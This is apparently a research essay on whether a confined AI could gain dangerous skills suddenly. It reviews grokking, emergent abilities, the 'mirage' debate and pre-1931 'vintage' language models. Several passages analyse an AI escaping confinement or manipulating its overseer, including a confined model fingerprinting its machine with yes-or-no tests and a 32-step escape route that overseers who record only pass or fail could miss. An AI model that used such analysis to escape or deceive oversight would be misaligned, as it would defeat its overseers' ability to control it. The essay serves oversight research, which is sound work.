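Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and the test, as expected from Pearl's argument. Less variety in the records also hurt performance. With 428 training structures, the learner coped less well with new systems, and with 195 it did poorly.

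Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it a text game in which one property of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. The model could change objects to find out which property mattered, and then had to choose an object. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could still succeed when the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse on texture when the experiments in each example ended as soon as they revealed the answer, so that none showed texture being tested or more than one failed experiment.

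These were small, tidy systems with few possible actions, and the researchers chose the language model's examples by trying ten sets and keeping the best. They also expect learners that practise to develop more reliable strategies than learners that only read. Still, the results refute the claim that a learner must have performed experiments before it can perform them well. As in the lock-picking example, the skill was unpractised. The records demonstrated how to experiment, so we can't infer from the study whether a learner could have invented the method.

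### Which skills need the real target?

A learner can get a method from records if the method works much the same way everywhere, as is true of a large part of programming, planning and searching for faults. Records also contain many facts about a target. If the learner's machine runs widely used software, whatever people have written about that software applies to the machine's copy. Reading may still leave gaps that practice would fill. For example, records of experts contain few beginners' mistakes, so they give a learner little help in recovering from its own.

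A learner needs feedback from the target itself to learn facts that vary between targets and that it has no record of, such as how the developers have configured a particular machine or what a particular overseer will believe. Even the geniuses in *That Alien Message* learn the senders' psychology by exchanging messages with them, and they get much of their physics by reading about the senders' experiments.

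A confined AI may need only a little feedback. If a machine could be set up in a billion equally likely ways, 30 well-chosen yes-or-no tests would identify the actual setup, and a system may run far more tests than that in an hour of ordinary work on the machine. People are harder to test because their answers are less consistent than a computer's, and an overseer who notices an attempt at manipulation may not allow another. A confined AI could therefore read a great deal about persuasion and still be unable to find out what would work on the person watching it.

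## Can a skill appear suddenly during training?

The barrier's fallback premise is that skill grows gradually, so overseers would see clumsy attempts before competent ones. The best-studied evidence against this premise is grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and then, much later in training, jumps to solving new ones. Grokking happens within a single model during training, so it is separate from the apparent jumps in skill between smaller and larger models.

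*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported an exception to the usual pattern, in which a neural network gains little from further training on examples it has already memorized. The researchers trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to fill in tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 12 comes after 11. The researchers used half of the table for training and the other half for testing.

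The network got nearly all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). On the half of the examples held out from training, it barely improved until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Someone who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another of their tasks, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point made the median time to generalize 40 to 50 percent longer. At that rate, going from 30 percent to 25 would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the training and test scores rose more or less together. The network never generalized on some operations, including *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where it only memorized its training examples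 even with 95 percent of the table.

### How a small network adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorized those sums, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right.

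The method is easiest to see on an ordinary clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each number is an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the numbers 0 to 112 go round *k* times, so the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. To add the angles of the two numbers, *A* = *w*ₖ*a* and *B* = *w*ₖ*b*, it uses the identities taught in school trigonometry:

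$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Suppose the sum is 100 + 50. The total is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. On the first circle, 37 scores 1, but the wrong answer 29 scores 0.998. The two answers are eight steps apart, and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113, almost a full turn. On the second circle, 29 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets 5 points and 29 gets about 1.4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, in general, a high-frequency circle separates neighbouring answers sharply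 but has several peaks, so the network needs more than one circle.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed everything else. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in an image-generating model that had grokked the same kind of sum. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", produces scores so similar that the formulas for either algorithm explain 81 percent of the variation in the other's scores. A good fit alone therefore doesn't identify the algorithm. The fit in Nanda and colleagues' network was 95 percent, and they also traced the calculation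 through the weights.

### The solution forms before the test score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network from the same training run, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on training examples when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the general method takes over. The run divides into three phases.

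| Phase | Passes through the data | Inside the network | Score on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network stores the training answers and doesn't use the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method grows steadily and starts to replace memory | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers fade away | Climbs rapidly to nearly perfect |

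A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one calculation. The general circuit grew for about 8,000 passes while the test score hardly changed, because the stored answers added noise that drowned it out on unseen sums. Weight decay, a rule that steadily pulls all the weights toward zero, made the stored answers fade. The test score jumped when the noise cleared, but the network had already learned how to add by then.

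Premise 4 assumes that gradual growth in a skill will be visible. Here the skill grew gradually, but the behaviour changed suddenly. An overseer with the right internal measure could have predicted the change, but Nanda and colleagues built their measure from the frequencies that the finished network used. They had no general way to predict when a jump would happen.

### Why the general method wins, and why it wins late

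Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. With weight decay, training reduces the sum

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ is the weights, ‖θ‖ their overall size and α the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights, which raise the second. The more efficient circuit is the one that reaches a given confidence with smaller weights. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorizing circuit appears first, and training then gradually shifts weight to its rival.

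A memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the data grows, while the general circuit's weights can stay the same size. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two circuits must be equally efficient at some critical amount of data. They drew four predictions from this and confirmed all of them.

The first prediction was about the size of the weights. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights for more data, while networks that used the general method did not. The second was that a network should lose the skill if training continued on too little data. The researchers took networks that had reached 100 percent on the test and kept training them on a small part of the same examples. Below a critical amount of data, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, though the networks had seen nothing new. The researchers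 call this ungrokking. The third prediction was that the strength of the weight decay wouldn't affect final accuracy, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Finally, near the critical amount of data, some networks should reach only partial accuracy on the test. At least 6 of 200 runs did, including one that settled at 83 percent.

Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, which is strong evidence for their theory. The theory's weak point is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step example. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly, and they call their explanation incomplete.

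A rival account attributes grokking to the size of the starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss formed an L, low for any weights above a certain size, while test loss formed a U, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but it generalizes only when its weights have shrunk into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. Varma and colleagues reply that large starting weights are just one way to make the general circuit slow to learn. But Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no circuits of this kind, so competition between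 circuits can't be the whole explanation.

On either account, the delay comes from particular conditions, such as scarce data or large starting weights. Developers can't count on a skill appearing late, or rule it out just by waiting. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a model of about 10 million weights that trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It scored about 98 percent on the kinds of sum it had practised but never got any of the 40 held-out sums right.

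### Delays in language models

Language models see most of their training text only once, so it isn't obvious that they should grok anything. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten saved versions from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed there. Then they matched groups of texts with similar test questions in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist science. Scores on the questions typically began to improve after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, and the delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later.

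OLMoE sends each text through a few of its many subnetworks, and Li and colleagues found that the routes for different texts became more similar during the delay. Test scores tracked this change much more closely than they tracked the loss. However, each correlation was calculated from at most ten saved versions of the model. Calling a text "memorized" is also a weaker claim here than in the arithmetic experiments, because a model that reads a text only once can have a low loss on it before seeing it.

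Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the OLMoE study fine-tuned each saved version before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the pattern. They ran a cleaner test on grammar, with models of 35 to 130 million weights. Each question paired a correct sentence with a slightly different incorrect one, and the model passed if it assigned the correct one a higher probability. They separated questions whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not. For five of six grammatical patterns, their main model reached 80 percent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. Randomly dividing the questions didn't produce comparable gaps.

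The delay between knowing particular phrases and applying a rule is real but mild. The models' training data may have contained many other phrases that follow the same rule, and the researchers chose patterns that the models would learn neither too early nor too late to measure. Neither study found a language model that showed no skill in a subject for most of its training and then mastered it.

### From almost no success to almost no failure

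Reinforcement learning has produced a sharper jump. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems called DELTA to test whether this kind of training can teach a model something it couldn't do at all, or whether, as some researchers think, it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

The main test used puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colours, and the player builds a factory that reads colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory had to accept a robot if its tape contained a certain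 sequence, such as red, yellow, yellow.

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights. It had 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't help, because it compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones, and no attempt is better if they all score zero.

So the researchers gave partial credit first. They ran each program on several test tapes and rewarded the model for the share it handled correctly. The score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. But partial credit had brought the model close enough to a solution that it occasionally succeeded. The researchers then rewarded only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs worked. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained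 model could solve all the test puzzles.

This is grokking in a looser sense. The network that learned division had memorized its training examples long before it could generalize, whereas this model couldn't solve even its training puzzles until the jump. It found a method late, and that method also worked on new puzzles.

The model also started with many of the skill's components, though the skill itself was undescribed, in the terms of the lock-picking example. Every prompt explained the rules and the language in full, with an example. In one failed attempt from before training, the model had already planned a factory that tracks how much of the sequence it has seen, which is the right idea. But the factory it built rejected the robot at the first wrong colour instead of going back to look for the sequence further along.

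The model also mastered the target puzzles without partial credit when it first practised simpler puzzles and then a related family about matching patterns. It didn't master them when the middle stage was an equally difficult family about binary numbers. On a harder family, where the factory had to add colours to the front of the tape, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) offers a mathematical theory of when such jumps happen. It treats tasks as chains of steps, where longer chains are harder. If the training tasks increase in length by small amounts, skill at each length makes the next one learnable, and progress is steady. If the gaps are large, the model gets almost no useful signal from the next length for a long time, then improves abruptly. Experiments on multiplying long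 numbers showed the same contrast. A developer who trains on a smooth range of difficulties should therefore see fewer sudden jumps.

A model's wrong answers may also hint that it is about to solve a problem. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems and examined its wrong answers. Those to problems it would soon solve tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning, as if several approaches were still open. But many of these "jumps" from unsolved to solved did not last. In one run, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way, so many of the jumps were probably due to luck on borderline problems.

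### What carried over to new problems

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that predict how objects bounce inside a container. They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The original model could already solve some of these, so they rewarded only complete success from the start. The success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70 percent.

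| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard level | Under 10% |
| Two kinds combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special set-ups in which the motion repeats perfectly | Near 0% |

The combined problems bear most directly on the argument that putting component skills together takes experience. The model succeeded on them without ever training on the combinations, and it had solved almost none of them beforehand. Sun and colleagues think it succeeded because the parts of a program can simply be joined, whereas combining ideas in mathematics often takes a new idea. Earlier tests in mathematics had found much weaker transfer. The repeating set-ups required a different approach, which the model didn't find.

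### Sudden, but not without experience

In each of these cases, the jump came on a task the model was being trained to do. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had seen more than 3,800 correct sums, thousands of times each. If Sun and colleagues kept to their usual settings, the *Manufactoria* model wrote roughly 346,000 programs during the 450 steps before its jump and got a score for each. These models had a great deal of experience with their tasks before the benefit became visible.

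Grokking therefore weakens premise 4 but barely affects premise 2, that skill requires practice or outside knowledge. The combined bouncing problems are the closest example of a skill gained without practice, but the model had practised each part in the same kind of program. Sun and colleagues report scores on those problems only from before and after training, so we can't tell from them whether the ability appeared suddenly.

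Whether a confined learner might suddenly gain a skill depends on which tasks its developers are training it on. If they train it to find software faults in a sandbox, months of poor scores are weak evidence that it will still do poorly next week. Inspecting its attempts more closely might help, because if even one in a thousand of the *Manufactoria* programs had worked during the plateau, there would have been about 350 successes to find. But if nothing in the training resembles persuading an overseer, grokking is no reason to expect that skill to appear suddenly.

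## Are sudden jumps real, or made by the way of scoring?

A sudden jump in skill might also come when developers replace a model with a larger one. Suppose a confined model fails every hacking test for a year, and its successor, ten times the size, passes most of them on its first day. The overseers would have had almost no warning, contrary to premise 4. In 2022 researchers, mostly at Google, reported that language models had already made jumps like this in other skills. Critics replied that the scoring method had created the jumps.

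Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow, then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

| Ability | Model | Weights when it appeared | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
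| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last example had already misled GPT-3's developers. When the model did no better than chance on WiC, they suspected its design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of network. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design at a larger size.

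The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion weights before its arithmetic improved sharply. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. They also warn that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities.

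### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) dispute both that these jumps are sharp and that they are unpredictable. They quote Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that performance is generally predictable but that skill at a particular task can "sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the models often improve smoothly and that the scoring distorts the improvement.

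Suppose that the loss on each token falls steadily as models grow. If *N* is the number of weights, and *c* and α are constants with α negative, the probability of getting one token right is

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

This rises smoothly with *N*. But if an answer has *n* tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is about

$$\text{score} \approx p(N)^n$$

A score that gives credit only for complete success is a threshold metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for such scores assumes that mistakes are independent. They admit this is false, but the formula's curves resemble the published ones.

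The same calculation applies to any task made of steps that must all succeed. For a task with 32 steps, it gives:

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right if all 32 are tried | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.6 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 30.4 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 31.4 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 72% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the average number of steps the model gets right rises by less than three, but its chance of finishing rises from 3 percent to 52 percent. A model has about an even chance of completing an *n*-step task when its chance of error at each step is 0.69/*n*, which is about 2 percent for 32 steps.

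We can test this on one of the best-known examples, GPT-3's three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues give its scores as 1 percent with 6 billion weights, 8 percent with 13 billion, and 80 percent with 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three digits that are right or wrong independently, the success rate per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22, 43 and 93 percent. That rate rose 21 points when the model roughly doubled in size and 50 more when it grew another thirteenfold, which is a fairly steady climb.

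Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they changed the metric. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, the models improved abruptly on answers of four or five digits. The improvement became smooth when the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

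Next, the researchers enlarged the test by generating more arithmetic questions. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it looks incapable. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance, and their scores rose roughly as the formula predicts.

Finally, they produced false emergence on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

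The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps arose that way. To investigate this, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests that produced many of the reports. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a continuous measure, the jumps they examined disappeared.

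Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models seem to be mirages. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with size even among smaller models whose scores stayed near chance, as the mirage account predicts. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores began to rise sharply. They also found jumps under metrics that give partial credit, such as ROUGE, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that ROUGE is itself a sharp metric, because in simulations it falls steeply when the error rate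 per token rises slightly.

A larger experiment avoids some of this argument. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

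On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in both languages. On these, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Since loss falls smoothly as models grow, a threshold in the loss would also appear as a threshold in model size.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which also began to improve only at the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the measure that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better:

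$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

Here *y*ⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ⱼ is the model's probability for option *j*. This score did improve before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times (0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

and before the threshold the models did no better than that.

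A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if the model learns nothing about the subject. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others. It scores 0.12 when it is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.02. If it instead spreads its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability grew smoothly.

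This answers part of the mirage argument well, but it shows a threshold rather than a leap, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues also didn't apply continuous measures to the word problems, where a threshold metric could have hidden earlier progress. The 2.2 figure depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer couldn't use it as a warning level.

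### Runs that learn and runs that don't

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run at each model size. The result of a run depends partly on chance, because a number called the random seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to the jumps when researchers train many models that differ only in their seeds.

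In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and another that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful models and the average score rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high because the successful group had become the larger one.

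Suppose 10 percent of small models learn a skill and score 90, while the rest score 0. At the next size, 60 percent learn it. The average rises from 9 to 54, though every model still scores either 0 or 90. A researcher who trained one model at each size would most likely see a jump from 0 to 90, but might see no change.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure of whether the model could get everything right, and they still found two groups.

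Training hundreds of large language models would cost far too much, so the researchers started with an existing open model, the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers to random values and continued training it on news text mixed with exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 percent of the data was exam questions, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, some runs still failed at the format, while the rest scored at least as well as random guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored about as well as random guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion weights did so consistently at 10 percent.

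The split persisted when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, but the skill was mostly giving an answer in the right form, which is much simpler than knowing the subject. The experiment also restarted only part of the model. It is therefore only suggestive evidence of how a large model would acquire a complex skill from scratch.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test distinguished between them. Most models with three layers scored around 70 percent, applying neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but a few had learned the wrong rule perfectly and scored 0. The larger models were better on average, but their scores varied more.

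These results count against both original positions. The jumps in individual runs can be real, since even on a continuous measure a model either has the skill or lacks it. But a run can jump at a larger size than the skill requires. In the addition experiment, some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became typical.

### What an average can hide

The mirage argument starts from a smoothly falling loss, but that loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and an average can fall smoothly even when its parts do not. For example, if a model learns 1,000 small skills, each suddenly and at a different time, and each removes a thousandth of the avoidable loss, the total loss will seem to fall steadily.

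*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models learn grammar, had raised this possibility. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to look for such hidden changes without knowing in advance which skills to test. The simplest version tracks the loss on each training example and groups the examples whose loss falls at the same time, since they probably depend on the same skill.

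An example may need several skills, however, so the researchers also divided each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. Training changes all the weights at once, and we can think of this as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the change in loss during one step is roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x) \rangle \times \langle b, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

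The first factor is the slope of the loss on *x* in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature. They choose directions in which the loss curves most sharply, then group examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

They tried both versions on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions, such as units and tens. Only the version that used directions also identified carrying, as when 7 + 8 makes 15 and the 1 moves to the next column. They also report finding interpretable skills in a model trained on English text.

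This evidence concerns changes over time within one run, whereas Wei and Schaeffer compared models of different sizes. It still weakens the inference that a smooth overall loss means smooth progress at every task. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves discuss the hypothesis that language consists of many separate subtasks, that larger networks can learn more of them, and that a task requiring a combination of subtasks becomes possible once a network has learned them all. They call this a very interesting idea that deserves more study.

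### Where the dispute stands

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that some sudden jumps are real and others come from the way of scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while others persist, for instance as a split between random seeds that succeed and those that fail. The original list of emergent abilities is a poor guide to how often real jumps happen, because so many entries depended on threshold metrics. But the strongest critique, that every jump disappears under a better metric, doesn't fit the experiments with seeds.

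Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve it for cases where a system reorganizes itself internally in a way that allows a simpler description of it. They think an abrupt rise in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, but thinks neural networks do have emergent properties, like other complex systems. For an overseer, the definition matters less than whether the next model will be able to do something the last one couldn't.

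That is still hard to answer for frontier models. The experiments with many seeds used small networks or partly restarted ones, and nobody trains a frontier model 200 times to measure how much its abilities depend on the random seed. Some researchers now look inside networks for earlier signs of a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treats the detection of sudden transitions and their internal precursors as a topic of its own.

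### What an overseer would see

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented the mirage paper as a reason to "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", referring to the concern that larger models might acquire unpredictable abilities. The paper is reassuring to an overseer only if someone is tracking a measure that improves smoothly.

Suppose escaping from a certain system takes 32 steps, and a confined model has a 90 percent chance of success at each. If the overseers run 20 full trials and record only whether the model gets out, they have about a 50 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might then conclude that the model can't escape. If they scored each step, they would find that the model was already good at every step and that a modest improvement would give it even odds of escaping.

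Overseers can score the steps of an escape route only if they have thought of that route, and a model might find a different one. They may also misread the scores. A rise from 90 to 98 percent on each step looks minor on a graph, but it makes completing a 32-step route about 15 times as likely if the steps are independent.

The chance of finishing can also rise without any improvement in skill at the individual steps. If the same model could detect each failed step and try it once more, with the same chance of success, it would complete each step 99 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all 32 would rise from 3 percent to 72 percent. Developers who give a model more time, or better tools for checking its work, could cause a jump like this without retraining it.

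The mirage account offers some support for premise 4. To go from 80 to 98 percent success per step, a model has to cut its error rate by a factor of ten, and during most of that time any escape attempt would usually fail. The failures would also reveal its progress, because it would often complete several steps before making a mistake. So if a skill is a long chain of familiar steps, overseers who look for partial progress should get some warning, provided the model makes attempts or they can test it properly.

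Developers have less protection if the skill depends on a single idea that a training run either finds or misses. The quantity that changes smoothly is then the share of runs that find the idea, and a developer who trains only one large model can't observe that share. If a tenth of runs would acquire the skill, the first model will probably lack it and fail tests for that reason. But a second model of the same size, trained on the same data with a different random seed, would still have a one in ten chance of acquiring it.

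## Can a model trained on text from before computers learn to program?

Premise 2 of the barrier is that skills come only from practice or from knowledge of the outside world. This is hard to test on ordinary language models because they have read about almost any skill a researcher might choose. Vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date, are the closest existing models to a learner that has never seen a skill described. If the date is early enough, the training text doesn't describe programming, though the model may still have component skills such as arithmetic, logic and following written instructions.

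### talkie and its twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they know of. talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. This text predates both Alan Turing's founding paper on computation, published in 1936, and the programming language Python, which appeared in 1991. It may still contain a few hints about programming. In 1843, for example, Ada Lovelace published what many people call the first program, a table of operations for Charles Babbage's unbuilt calculating engine.

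For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

Both models are weak by current standards. Talkie's training took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Training the version of GPT-3 that got 8 percent of three-digit additions right took a similar number.

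### Learning Python from the prompt

Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and their modern counterparts on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and describes what it should do, and the model has to write the code. The prompt also contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, so the models could learn only in context.

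The model needed some examples, because Python's notation is a convention that nobody could work out from first principles. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn the notation from a few functions and use it to solve a different problem.

The scoring was lenient. Each model had 100 attempts at a problem, and one correct program was enough. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of solving the problem is

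$$1 - (1-p)^{100}$$

A model that writes a correct program once in 100 attempts would therefore solve the problem about 63 percent of the time.

Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code in their training data. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. Levine and colleagues say the ability must improve a great deal before it is notable.

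Their best example involves a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the function that encodes a message, and talkie had to write the one that decodes it. If we number the letters from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*, the encoding function replaces letter *x* with

$$(x + 5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet wraps around. The letter *y* is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, which wraps around to 3, or *d*. To get back, the function must compute

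$$(x - 5) \bmod 26$$

which turns 3 into −2 and wraps around to 24. talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus.

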